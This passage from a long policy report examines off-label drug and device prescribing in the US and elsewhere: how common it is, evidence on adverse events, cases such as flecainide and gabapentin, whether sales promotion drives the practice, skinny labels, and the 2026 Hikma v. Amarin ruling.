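Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) reports that doctors wrote about 725 million prescriptions for the 160 drugs that year. About 150 million of these, or 21%, were for conditions the drugs were not approved to treat. Of those 150 million, about 41 million had good evidence behind them and 109 million, or 73%, had little or none. So roughly one in seven of all the prescriptions was off-label with little or no evidence to support it.

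These are estimates from a sample, with 95% confidence intervals of 127 to 173 million for off-label prescriptions and 61% to 84% for the share without support. The study classified prescriptions only by the condition treated, so a prescription for an approved condition counted as on-label even if the doctor gave an adult drug to a child or doubled the approved dose.

The off-label share varies widely between drugs. It was 83% of prescriptions for gabapentin and 81% for amitriptyline, an antidepressant. It was 46% for epilepsy drugs as a group and 46% for heart drugs other than those for cholesterol and blood pressure.

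Trazodone is a more recent example of a drug that doctors mostly prescribe off-label. The FDA approved it in 1981 for depression only. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85% of them for conditions other than depression, mainly insomnia. Whether it works for insomnia is disputed. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it, but two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective.

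Spending on trazodone for insomnia came to about $195 million in 2019. A trial for FDA approval typically costs $19 million, so that year's spending would have paid for about ten trials. But the makers of cheap generics like trazodone have little reason to pay for one.

The broadest recent study, Blankart and Lichtenberg's *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025), covers 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 people reported in a national household survey between 2016 and 2021. It classes 25% of them as off-label on a broad definition of approved use and 44% on a narrow one. Among the earlier estimates it lists, the off-label share in one series from doctors' offices rose from 30% in 1993 to 38% in 2008, and the share in a study of cancer drugs was 41%.

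Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients who had a condition for which the drug was contraindicated. That figure is doubtful because they matched drugs to broad disease categories, so they might have counted a warning about one severe form of an illness as applying to every patient with the illness. The share also jumped from 47% in 2017 to 58% in 2018, which looks more like a change in the data than in how doctors prescribe.

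About 49% of off-label prescriptions were contraindicated, compared with 56% of prescriptions for approved uses. In these data, doctors who prescribed off-label were no more likely to go against one of the label's warnings. Part of the gap may come from the method, since a patient with many illnesses is more likely to have both a condition that the drug is approved for and one that rules it out.

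### Children

*Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings* (Hoon, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) used surveys of US doctors' offices from 2006 to 2015. It covered only drugs that act throughout the body and checked each order against the approved age, weight and condition. Doctors ordered at least one drug off-label at 18.5% of children's visits. In three-quarters of those cases, the reason was an unapproved condition rather than the child's age or weight.

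Among visits with at least one drug order, the off-label share rose from 42% in 2006 to 47% in 2015, according to Rutgers University, where several of the researchers work. This excludes the many visits that end without a drug order. The share for newborns was about 83%. The overall share rose even though Congress had by then been rewarding paediatric trials for years and had given the FDA power to require them. Those measures may have slowed the rise.

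Off-label rates vary widely across other countries and settings. In *Paediatric drug use with focus on off-label prescriptions in Swedish outpatient care*, Olsson, Kimland and colleagues (2011) examined all 2.19 million prescriptions that Swedish pharmacies dispensed to children outside hospital in 2007 and classed 13.5% as off-label. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of research from 2012 to 2022, reports rates from 3.3% in a non-clinical setting in Italy to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns.

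### Devices

Figures for devices are scarcer and usually concern a single product. *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions* reports on a heart stent that dissolves over time. Between 2013 and 2016, 93 hospitals in Germany and Austria enrolled 3,082 patients who received one, 75% of them off-label. Blood clots in the stent after 30 days were more common in the off-label group, at 1.08% (about 25 patients) compared with 0.26% (about two). However, the off-label patients were sicker to begin with. More of them had come in with a severe heart attack, and more had disease in all three main arteries.

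Off-label use of a new device can also spread quickly. In 2002 the FDA approved a bone-growth protein, rhBMP-2, for use with a cage when fusing the lower spine from the front. According to *Postoperative Cyst Associated with Bone Morphogenetic Protein Use*, surgeons used it in 0.7% of spinal fusions in 2002 and 25% in 2006. Its most common use between 2003 and 2007 was in fusing the lower spine from the back, which the label did not cover.

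Some surgeons also used the protein in the neck. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* recounts that the FDA warned of life-threatening complications from this use in July 2008. Two later reviews, organised through Yale University, found no significant difference in two-year spinal fusion rates between the product and a graft of the patient's own bone. Surgeons had adopted a product that carried new risks and did not clearly outperform the older method.

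Experience with drug-coated stents was more reassuring. *Drug-Eluting Stents in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* reports that by 2005, US doctors were using them in 80% to 90% of procedures to reopen heart arteries. Reports of late blood clots then led regulators to look into off-label use. Several later studies and meta-analyses supported the stents' safety in patients treated off-label.

### Why the share is hard to measure

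US prescriptions rarely include the diagnosis, and the insurance databases that researchers often use don't link each drug to a condition, so researchers turn to other sources, which have their own gaps. Radley and colleagues relied on doctors' reports of a few days' work. The household survey behind the two 2025 studies links drugs to conditions, but it depends on what people remember and are willing to disclose. Some may not mention a mental illness, which would make an on-label prescription look off-label or remove it from the data.

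The definition of a match matters just as much. Under Blankart and Lichtenberg's narrow definition, the drug must be approved for the particular condition linked to the prescription. Under their broad one, it need only be approved for some condition the patient has. Gabapentin is approved for epilepsy but not for migraine, so if a woman with epilepsy takes it for migraine, her prescription is off-label under the narrow definition and on-label under the broad one. The national off-label share is 44% under the narrow definition and 25% under the broad one.

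Vijay, Becker and Ross (2018), in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*, deliberately chose a method that would give a low figure. They included only visits with a single diagnosis, and counted a visit as on-label if at least one of the drugs was approved for that diagnosis. If a doctor treated depression with an approved antidepressant and a stimulant not approved for depression, the visit counted as on-label. By this measure, 12.9% of psychiatric visits in 2012 and 2013 were off-label. Since the typical patient took two psychiatric drugs, the off-label share of individual prescriptions could be quite different.

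Even experts reviewing the same records disagree about how much use is off-label. In *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care*, clinicians and pharmacists separately reviewed 951 drug treatments of seriously ill children. The clinicians counted 18.4% as off-label and the pharmacists 32.9%. Most of the clinicians' cases involved an unapproved condition, while the pharmacists most often found an unapproved dose. Doctors may therefore be prescribing off-label without noticing.

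Broad US estimates of the off-label share of outpatient prescriptions range from 21% to 44%, depending on choices like these. To narrow that range much, researchers would need a record of why each patient received each drug, rather than more data of the same kind.

### Adverse events in Quebec

A group of clinics in Quebec used an electronic system that required doctors to enter the reason for every new prescription and the reason for stopping any drug. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) used these records in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* to follow 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They tracked each prescription until the patient stopped taking the drug or the study ended in December 2010.

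Doctors prescribed off-label in 17,847 cases, or 11.8%, and 14,431 of these lacked strong scientific evidence (Healio, 2015). The researchers counted evidence as strong if it included at least one randomised controlled trial. About 9.5% of all the prescriptions were therefore both off-label and without strong evidence. In the United States, the share was 15% based on Radley and colleagues' figures, which used a different test of evidence.

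An adverse drug event, for this study, was a harmful effect that led the doctor to stop the drug. The Hospitalist's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* gives examples, including hallucinations in patients taking trazodone for insomnia and agitation in patients taking amitriptyline for migraine. The researchers found 3,484 events in all. They expressed the rate per 10,000 person-months, which is the equivalent of 1,000 people each taking a drug for ten months:

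| Type of use | Events per 10,000 person-months | Risk relative to on-label use, after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

If 100 people each took a drug for a year, about 1.5 would have an adverse event with on-label use and 2.4 with off-label use. Off-label uses with strong evidence had a rate close to that of on-label uses, so almost all of the extra risk came from those without it.

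That result is less certain than it looks, because only 3,416 prescriptions were for off-label uses backed by strong evidence. The confidence interval runs from a risk 12% lower than that of on-label use to one 38% higher. Eguale and colleagues described the two risks as the same, but their data show only that any difference was probably modest.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the share of harm linked to off-label use. The overall rate was 13.2, only slightly above the on-label rate, which implies that off-label prescriptions made up about a tenth of all treatment time and caused about one in seven of the side effects that made patients stop a drug. If doctors had replaced every off-label prescription with an approved one of average risk, the number of these side effects would have fallen by about 5%.

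### Whether sicker patients explain the difference

Doctors may prescribe drugs off-label when a patient is frail or has already tried everything else, and such patients are more likely to react badly to any drug. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist in the Scottish health service, raised this objection in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*. He was not surprised by the findings, and said companies may have left these patients out of their trials partly because of this vulnerability.

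Eguale and colleagues adjusted for several differences between patients and drugs. Patients on five to seven drugs had more than three times the risk of those on the fewest, a far larger difference than the one between off-label and on-label use. Sicker patients were less likely to receive drugs off-label, perhaps because doctors were less willing to experiment on them, which would weaken the objection. But in the United States, Blankart and Lichtenberg found that people with more off-label prescriptions were in worse health, even after adjusting for 477 medical conditions. They describe their results as correlations and don't claim that off-label use made anyone ill.

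The contrast between uses with and without strong evidence also counts against the objection. If frailty explained the extra risk, we would expect it in off-label patients generally, but those whose treatment had strong evidence did about as well as patients on approved treatments. The study can't rule out a narrower version of the objection. Doctors probably try well-supported options first, so patients who end up on unsupported ones may be those for whom the rest have failed.

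Doctors' attitudes could also have affected the count. A doctor who is unsure whether a drug works may stop it at the first sign of a side effect, but continue an approved treatment that causes the same one. The system would then record more events for unsupported uses even if patients had the same symptoms.

Research on children is less clear. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports on 230 patients at an Italian hospital, where 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones led to an adverse reaction. Children who took two or three drugs off-label had much higher odds of a reaction, but they may have been taking more drugs overall. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* describes an earlier review, which concluded that good evidence on the question was lacking, partly because studies defined off-label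 use differently.

### The heart drugs that killed

The Quebec method can only detect harm that a doctor recognises. Two heart drugs from the late 1980s show how much harm it could miss. The FDA cites them as its example of a treatment that a trial discredited.

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for heart rhythm disturbances that were life-threatening or caused symptoms. The labels stated that nobody had tested the drugs in patients who had had a heart attack, and that there was no evidence they prolonged life. According to the FDA's 2017 memorandum, many doctors immediately began prescribing the drugs to patients who had recently had a heart attack and had extra heartbeats on their electrocardiograms, but felt no symptoms from them.

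After a heart attack, patients with these extra beats are more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors had a plausible reason to expect them to prevent deaths. By 1987 the practice was so common that the US National Institutes of Health began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test it.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports on 1,498 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers gave 755 of them one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients taking the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause as those on placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die from a rhythm disturbance. The confidence interval for the 2.5 figure ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance was a very unlikely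 explanation.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. The electrocardiograms improved, as the doctor had hoped. A cardiologist with 30 such patients might have lost two or three in a year instead of one, but would have had no reason to blame the drug, since people often die of rhythm disturbances after a heart attack. Only the comparison with a placebo group showed that the drug was killing patients.

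Both manufacturers then told doctors to reserve the drugs for life-threatening rhythm disturbances. Bristol-Myers announced in 1991 that it would withdraw encainide, while flecainide stayed on the market with a prominent warning. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too widely, avoiding the drug in patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. If so, doctors again assumed that a finding about one group of patients held for another, this time in avoiding the drug rather than prescribing it.

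### When there was some evidence

Only a theory supported the off-label use of the heart drugs. Other harmful uses also had supporting evidence, but it did not come from trials designed to test those uses.

The FDA had approved the hormone drugs Premarin and Prempro for symptoms of menopause and for preventing osteoporosis. Doctors also prescribed them to prevent heart disease after menopause, because many studies had found less heart disease among women who took oestrogen. When the government-funded Women's Health Initiative compared the drugs with a placebo, women on Prempro had more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancer. The researchers stopped the Prempro trial after five of its planned eight years. The women in the earlier studies had chosen to take hormones, and may have been healthier than those who had not.

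The Quebec study has the same weakness as the hormone studies, where a difference between the groups probably made a harmful treatment look protective. In Quebec, such a difference could make off-label treatment look more harmful than it is.

Experts can endorse an off-label use that later proves harmful. Doctors widely gave drugs that stimulate red blood cell production to patients whose anaemia came from cancer itself, although the FDA had approved the drugs only for other conditions, including anaemia caused by chemotherapy. Federal health programmes used a compendium to decide what to pay for, and it listed this unapproved use as medically accepted. Controlled trials later found that the drugs shortened cancer patients' survival and raised the risk of relapse. A study that treated a listing in that compendium as proof of good evidence would have classed this use as supported.

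### An off-label use that worked

Drugs that prevent vomiting during chemotherapy have a better record when used off-label. Daniel Horton, senior author on the study of children's visits, cites them as an example of off-label treatment backed by high-quality evidence. According to Rutgers, they also work well against vomiting in children from more common causes, such as viruses.

The outcome was also much easier to observe than with the heart drugs. A parent can see within hours whether a child has stopped vomiting. Since most children with a stomach virus recover anyway, doctors still needed trials to show that the drug made a difference. But if it had made the vomiting worse, they would have had a fair chance of noticing. Informal experience with an off-label use is much less reliable when the harm is delayed, rare or easily mistaken for the disease.

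Blankart and Lichtenberg also accept that some off-label uses may match or outperform the approved options. They cite a 2022 review of the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase as a stroke treatment, which was then an off-label use.

### The label or the evidence

This research suggests that the risk of harm depends more on whether a use is backed by good evidence than on whether it is on the label. In Quebec, off-label uses backed by a randomised trial had about the same rate of adverse events as approved uses. The heart drugs caused deaths because doctors prescribed them before anyone had tested whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. The use of drugs for vomiting in children was also off-label, but it proved helpful.

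In a commentary on the Quebec study, Chester Good and Walid Gellad would give the label more weight. They point out that even when researchers have studied an off-label use, they have rarely examined doses and interactions with other drugs and diseases as closely as the FDA requires for approval. One favourable trial is therefore not a full substitute for a label, which reflects evidence on more than whether the drug works.

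The label is also a practical warning, because off-label uses often lack evidence. About four in five off-label prescriptions in Quebec lacked it, as did nearly three in four in Radley and colleagues' study. The label is a much poorer guide in cancer care, where Shea and colleagues judged 91% of the off-label uses in an expert compendium to be well accepted. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because they started from a list that experts had already approved.

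A strict ban on off-label prescribing in Quebec would have stopped 14,431 prescriptions that lacked strong evidence, but also 3,416 that had it. A use limit based on evidence would avoid some of that loss, but someone would have to grade each use, keep the grades current and resist accepting weak studies, as experts did with the anaemia drugs.

It also means that leakage alone is a poor measure of danger. Suppose 40% of one product's use falls outside its limit, but careful trials support nine-tenths of that use. Then 4% of its total use is untested. If 15% of another product's use falls outside its limit and four-fifths of that is untested, then 12% of its total use is untested, three times as much.

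## Whether the seller's promotion causes off-label use

Restricting sellers' promotion can reduce untested use only if the promotion causes some of that use. There is little evidence on whether it does, despite the extensive legal effort to police promotion. Kesselheim (2024), in a report for a US health research agency, notes that few studies have examined how marketing affects off-label prescribing. Most of these studies concern sales visits to doctors, which the industry calls detailing.

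### Neurontin

The best-documented case is Neurontin, the brand of gabapentin sold by Parke-Davis, which Pfizer later acquired. By the mid-1990s the FDA had approved it only as an add-on treatment for partial seizures in patients over 12, at doses of up to 1,800 milligrams a day. Few patients needed it for that use, and many more had chronic pain or psychiatric conditions. Much of what is known about the company's off-label promotion comes from documents that emerged in lawsuits, including a whistleblower's suit settled for $430 million in 2004.

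One method was to fill the medical literature with articles about the new uses. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how Parke-Davis hired two medical communication firms, which paid clinicians to work with ghostwriters on articles for medical journals. Researchers later matched seven published articles to one firm's sponsorship; four were favourable to the drug and three were neutral. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* reports that the company also sponsored trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain.

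The seller also promoted gabapentin through sales visits to doctors. A market research firm had been paying doctors to fill in a short form after each visit, and the whistleblower's lawyers obtained the forms by subpoena. *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* (Steinman, Harper and colleagues, 2007) analysed 116 forms, mostly from 1996, filled in by 97 doctors. Two-thirds of the visits lasted five minutes or less, and more than half were to doctors who were not neurologists. In 38% of the visits, the main message the doctor wrote down included at least one off-label use. Afterwards, 46% of the doctors said they would prescribe or recommend the drug more often, and none said less often.

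Doctors were about as likely to plan to prescribe more of the drug after hearing only about seizures as after hearing about unapproved uses. If the visits did change prescribing, a lawful sales pitch might also have increased off-label use, because a doctor who heard about the drug for seizures could then try it for pain. The forms can't show this directly because they record intentions rather than prescriptions, and Steinman and colleagues had no comparison group of unvisited doctors.

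According to Radley and colleagues, 83% of gabapentin prescriptions were off-label by 2001. The campaign probably contributed, but doctors also had their own reasons to try the drug. Nerve pain is common and hard to treat, and controlled trials later found that gabapentin helped with it, though most of those trials had not been published when the sales representatives were visiting doctors. In 2002 the FDA approved the drug for nerve pain that follows shingles.

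### Gabapentin after the campaign

If promotion had been sustaining the off-label use, it should have fallen when promotion ended. By 2010 the settlement was six years old and cheap generics had taken over the market, so companies had little reason to promote the drug.

Gabapentin prescriptions rose anyway, from 24.2 million in 2010 to 58.9 million in 2024, and the number of people receiving the drug rose from 5.8 million to 15.5 million. These figures come from a count of gabapentin dispensed by US retail pharmacies, which researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made and HealthDay's *Rate of Gabapentin Prescribing Increasing Since 2010* (2025) reported. The rate rose from 79.5 prescriptions per 1,000 people in 2010 to 170.6 in 2016, then more slowly to 177.6 in 2024. By 2024 gabapentin was the fifth most dispensed drug in the country, up from tenth in 2017, according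 to Drug Topics' *Gabapentin Rises to Fifth Most Prescribed Medication in Community Pharmacy* (2025).

These counts don't include diagnoses, so they don't show the off-label share. But the approved uses are still only partial seizures and pain after shingles, and neither condition is likely to have become twice as common in six years, so most of the growth was probably off-label.

Several things other than promotion could explain the increase. Doctors were under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids and needed something else to offer patients in pain. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pharmacy Times' *Why Gabapentinoid Prescribing Is Rising Despite Declines in Opioid Use* also describes more patients taking gabapentin or its close relative pregabalin together with an opioid. Price probably mattered too. Most of the increase was in gabapentin, a cheap generic that nobody had much reason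 to promote. Pfizer had a strong incentive to promote pregabalin, which it sold under patent until 2019, yet pregabalin use had changed little since 2008, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Fresh data finds gabapentin use trends upward in U.S* (2024).

Gabapentin also spread to new prescribers. Advanced practitioners, a group that includes nurse practitioners, prescribed it to 2.5 people per 1,000 in 2010 and 19.5 per 1,000 in 2024. Many of these prescribers probably never met a Neurontin sales representative, and learned to use the drug from colleagues, textbooks and patients already taking it.

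This evidence does not rule out the original campaign as a cause. A company's promotion may start a prescribing habit that continues after the promotion ends, and the sponsored articles stayed in the literature after the sales force had stopped promoting the drug. Nobody can observe how widely doctors would have used gabapentin for pain if Parke-Davis had promoted it only for seizures. But once the use was established, it no longer depended on the company's promotion.

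### When hospitals restrict sales visits

Some university hospitals limit sales visits, which gives researchers a way to isolate their effect. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictions on pharmaceutical detailing reduced off-label prescribing of antidepressants and antipsychotics*, studied what paediatricians and child psychiatrists prescribed at 31 academic medical centres between January 2006 and June 2009. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in prescribing after a centre introduced restrictions with the change over the same period where no new restriction applied. Larkin and colleagues estimated these effects on the number of prescriptions for children:

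| | Approved uses | Off-label uses |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted drugs | down 34% | down 11% |
| Drugs not promoted | up 14% | up 35% |

Larkin and colleagues took the 11% fall as a sign that sales representatives had been promoting the drugs for unapproved uses. Lawful promotion for approved uses may also have led doctors to prescribe the drugs off-label, as it could have with Neurontin. In a passage quoted by Mad in America, the researchers concluded that sales visits influence doctors more than FDA approval does for these classes of drug.

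Off-label prescribing of unpromoted drugs rose after the restrictions. Sales representatives promote brand-name drugs rather than generics, as The Incidental Economist points out, so doctors seem to have switched to generics when the visits became rarer. If the doctors at one centre had been writing 100 off-label prescriptions for promoted drugs and 100 for other drugs, they would write 89 and 135 after the restriction, and the total would rise from 200 to 224. The total would fall only if unpromoted drugs had made up less than about a quarter of it beforehand. The restrictions changed which drugs children received off-label, but they may not have reduced how many children received one.

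A later study by Larkin's team covered eight classes of drug and doctors at 19 centres in five states, according to NIMH's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Restricting drug representative visits cuts prescribing of promoted drugs by doctors* reports that prescribing of promoted drugs fell most at centres with the strictest policies, such as those that banned salespeople from patient care areas and penalised violations. That pattern strengthens the case that the restrictions caused the change. But the study measured prescribing in general, so it provides little evidence about off-label use.

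### The claim that sales visits favour approved uses

Some economists think sales visits steer doctors towards approved uses. The most detailed evidence comes from *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing and the Effects of Physician Detailing* (Shapiro, 2016), which studies AstraZeneca's antipsychotic Seroquel between 2001 and 2006. Twice in that period, new research showed that Seroquel's side effects compared well with those of its rivals. Each time, the company sharply increased its visits to primary care doctors, but it couldn't reach them all at once. Shapiro could therefore compare what each doctor prescribed after the research came out but before a visit with what they prescribed after the visit.

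The news alone had no visible effect. After the second piece of research, each visit led to about 0.15 extra prescriptions a month, or one for every seven visits, and almost all of them were for approved uses. After the first, the effect was half as large and not statistically significant, and most of the extra prescriptions were off-label. Over the whole period, 31% to 39% of the extra prescriptions from visits were for off-label uses, compared with about 42% of all prescriptions. Visits therefore added a little off-label use but slightly lowered its share of all prescriptions. Shapiro suggests that regulators may want to spend less effort on conduct with so little effect, even when the company's intent is bad.

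The company may well have intended to promote off-label use. It made many visits to doctors who never prescribed an antipsychotic for an approved use, which is hard to explain if it wanted only approved prescriptions. The study also measures only the effect of one more visit for a drug that doctors already knew, not how the off-label uses began or what articles, conferences and paid speakers contributed.

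*How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health-Care Use and Disability* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2023) is a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It found that 68.5% of the use of drugs approved before 1966 was off-label, compared with 35.4% for drugs approved between 1993 and 2012. Companies spend most of their marketing money on new drugs, and cut spending on a drug by 50% to 60% in the years just after generic versions arrive. If promotion were the main cause of off-label use, the newest drugs should be used off-label the most. Blankart and Lichtenberg conclude that sales visits, if anything, reinforce approved uses, and that policy should concentrate on old drugs.

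The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the effect of visits directly, and the age pattern has other explanations. Doctors have had decades to find new uses for an old drug, while its makers have had little reason to add those uses to the label. The effects of promotion can also continue after the promotion stops. Gabapentin is now an older drug with heavy off-label use and little marketing, so a snapshot of today's prescriptions would make promotion look harmless, even though gabapentin is the case where promotion's role is best documented. They also took their list of approved uses from a French database, which may not match the American labels of the drugs their patients were taking.

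Blankart and Lichtenberg criticise Larkin and colleagues for not checking whether the centres that restricted visits had more off-label use to begin with. A difference-in-differences comparison can allow for different starting levels, which weakens this objection. It would be a more serious problem if the trend in prescribing at those centres had already differed from the trend at other centres before the restrictions.

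A survey about Vascepa, the fish-oil drug in *Amarin v. FDA*, found mixed evidence that promotion causes off-label use. According to Dartmouth's *New Research Examines How Drug Promotion Rules Impact Physician Prescribing Practices*, 38% of doctors who had received company information about its off-label use reported prescribing it off-label, compared with 7% of those who had not. But companies tend to approach the doctors most likely to prescribe, which could explain some of the gap. To avoid this problem, the survey included an experiment that randomly assigned doctors to read one of several descriptions of a similar, hypothetical drug. Among those who read only about the approved use, 35% believed that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk. Adding the company's off-label claim, with disclaimers, raised the figure to 37%. Many doctors had apparently inferred the unproven benefit from the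 proven one. However, a written claim is less persuasive than a good sales representative, and the experiment did not track real prescriptions.

### Skinny labels and the silent seller

Generic drugs offer a different test of whether promotion causes off-label use, because the law sometimes gives their makers a strong reason not to promote a use. A drug may have two approved uses, only one of which is still under patent. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic maker can ask the FDA to approve its copy for the unpatented use alone. It files a section viii statement and omits the patented use from its label, which must otherwise match the brand's. This shortened label is called a skinny label. If the company then encourages doctors to use its product for the omitted use, the patent holder can sue.

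The omission has little effect at the pharmacy. State law allows or requires the pharmacist to supply an equivalent generic, and the prescription rarely shows whether the patient has the condition on the generic's label or the one its maker left off. *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer* notes that pharmacies are likely to substitute any equivalent generic even when its label lacks the new use, which is one reason companies seldom pay to add uses to old drugs.

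Generic versions of the cancer drug imatinib were often used for a disease their labels omitted. The first US generics, in 2016, had labels that covered chronic myelogenous leukaemia but left out gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. *Indication-Specific Generic Uptake of Imatinib Demonstrates the Impact of Skinny Labeling* (2022) followed 2,000 insured adults who started the drug between then and September 2020. Of those with the leukaemia, 88% started on a generic, compared with 85% of those with the tumours. Adjusting for patient differences widens the gap to perhaps eight percentage points, but within three years more than 90% of new patients in both groups started on generics. About four in ten patients who started on a generic were taking it for the tumours.

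Sales and prescription figures for Vascepa give a rough minimum for off-label use of its generics. By the time generics arrived, more than 75% of Vascepa's sales came from a cardiovascular use that the generics' labels left out. In early 2023, four generics together held 40% of prescriptions, according to Generics Bulletin's *Amarin Investor Heat Intensifies, Despite ‘Unprecedented’ Vascepa Fortitude*. If prescriptions were divided between uses in roughly the same way as sales, the labelled use accounted for at most 25% of all prescriptions. Even if every patient with the labelled use took a generic, at least three in eight generic prescriptions would have been for the omitted use.

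Skinny labels only show what happens when one product's label omits a use that doctors have already heard about. The brand's maker had studied the use and the FDA had approved it for the brand, so prescribing the generic for it is mostly medically harmless, and it saves money. Marquette University Law School's *The Skinny-Label Case* cites a 2024 estimate that skinny-label generics saved Medicare $14.6 billion on 15 drugs between 2015 and 2021. The evidence does support a narrower conclusion, that leaving a use off the label barely reduces it when users already know the product works for that use and the product costs less than the alternative.

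Enforcing a limit on how a drug is used means putting pressure on the prescriber, as British doctors found with pregabalin. They usually prescribe drugs by generic name, which lets the pharmacist choose the supplier. *Barriers for Access to New Medicines* reports that when pregabalin was still under patent for nerve pain but no longer for its first uses, doctors faced threats of legal action if they prescribed it for nerve pain by its generic name.

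### Hikma v. Amarin

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided how much responsibility a generic maker bears when patients use its drug for a patented purpose. Amarin, which makes Vascepa, wanted to hold a competitor liable for encouraging such use of a generic version. Amarin had earlier sued the FDA for the right to talk about an unapproved use of Vascepa.

In 2016, Hikma applied to sell a generic version of Amarin's drug Vascepa, which was then approved only for severely high triglycerides. Hikma later persuaded a court to invalidate Amarin's patents on that use. In 2019, after a trial in about 8,000 patients, the FDA also approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in certain patients taking statins, and Amarin obtained two patents on the new use. Hikma left the new use off its label, won approval in May 2020 and began selling the generic later that year. At launch, Hikma stated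 that the FDA had not approved its product for any Vascepa use other than severely high triglycerides. Amarin sued within a month of the launch.

Amarin could not point to a sales representative telling doctors to prescribe the generic for heart patients. It relied on indirect signs:

- Hikma called its product "generic Vascepa" and cited Vascepa's total sales in press releases.
- Its label described a study that included patients taking statins, and did not warn against the cardiovascular use.
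- Its patient leaflet mentioned side effects in people with heart disease.
- Its website listed the drug under "hypertriglyceridemia", a broader category than the severe form on its label.

Amarin also argued that Hikma knew most of Vascepa's sales were for the patented use. In earlier litigation, Hikma had used an exhibit showing that the share was at least 75%, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Revives Induced Infringement Claims* (2024).

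The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, revived it in 2024 because a doctor could plausibly read Hikma's statements as encouragement. The court had taken a similar approach in a case about the heart drug carvedilol, in which Teva faced a $235 million award even though it had removed from its label the patented use that the brand's maker had identified.

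On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Federal Circuit. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the question was whether Hikma had actively encouraged the patented use, and that it was not enough for doctors to read its statements that way. The Fed Circuit Blog (2026) quotes her as writing that "mere knowledge" of actual infringing uses does not make a distributor liable. Hikma's label matched Amarin's because the law required it to, and calling a generic equivalent to the brand is normal industry practice. Failing to warn doctors against the patented use was an omission rather than an active step. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Unanimously Reverses Federal Circuit in Hikma v. Amarin* explains that the sales figures were the vaguest evidence, because a doctor would have had to read a press release meant for investors, infer which use produced the revenue, and take that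 as a hint.

Hikma asked the Court to limit liability to express encouragement, but the Court held that implicit encouragement could also create liability if it is clear and affirmative. In July the Federal Circuit withdrew its earlier judgment and sent the case back to the trial court in Delaware.

*Hikma* is a patent case and does not change misbranding law. But under both *Hikma* and the FDA's 2021 rule on intended use, a seller is not liable merely because it knows that most customers use its product outside the label. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *High Court’s ‘Skinny Label’ Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) expect software and device companies to rely on the ruling when patent holders accuse them of encouraging customers to infringe, though one doubted that it would reach far because those industries lack the labelling rules that explained Hikma's conduct.

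The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) notes that the ruling may give brand makers less reason to study new uses of existing drugs, as Amarin did with Vascepa.

### How much promotion explains

No study divides off-label use among its causes, so any overall figure would be a guess. The nearest thing to a measurement is Larkin and colleagues' 11%, which covers only promoted drugs prescribed to children at university hospitals over a few years. Promotion as a whole may account for more than 11%, because those hospitals restricted sales visits without necessarily ending them, and companies had other ways to reach doctors. Shapiro's results for Seroquel suggest a smaller effect. Most off-label use of a drug that doctors already know would probably continue if sales visits stopped.

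Promotion probably matters more when a use is new. Surgeons would have had little reason to put a steroid in Acclarent's sinus device if the company hadn't designed it for that purpose and told them so. Neurontin's campaign also came early, when few doctors had experience using the drug for pain. A ban on the seller's promotion in those first years may prevent a habit from forming, but it does little to change an existing one.

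Many of the drugs with the highest off-label shares are past that stage. Trazodone and amitriptyline are generics, and doctors prescribe them for insomnia and migraine because they have done so for years and patients can afford them. Expert compendia can also spread a use by leading insurers to pay for it, as happened with the anaemia drugs that later proved harmful in cancer patients. At the *Hikma* hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that instead of suing the companies that sell generics, brand makers could sue the insurers whose payment decisions drive the drugs' off-label use.

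## Whether prosecutions and settlements deterred companies

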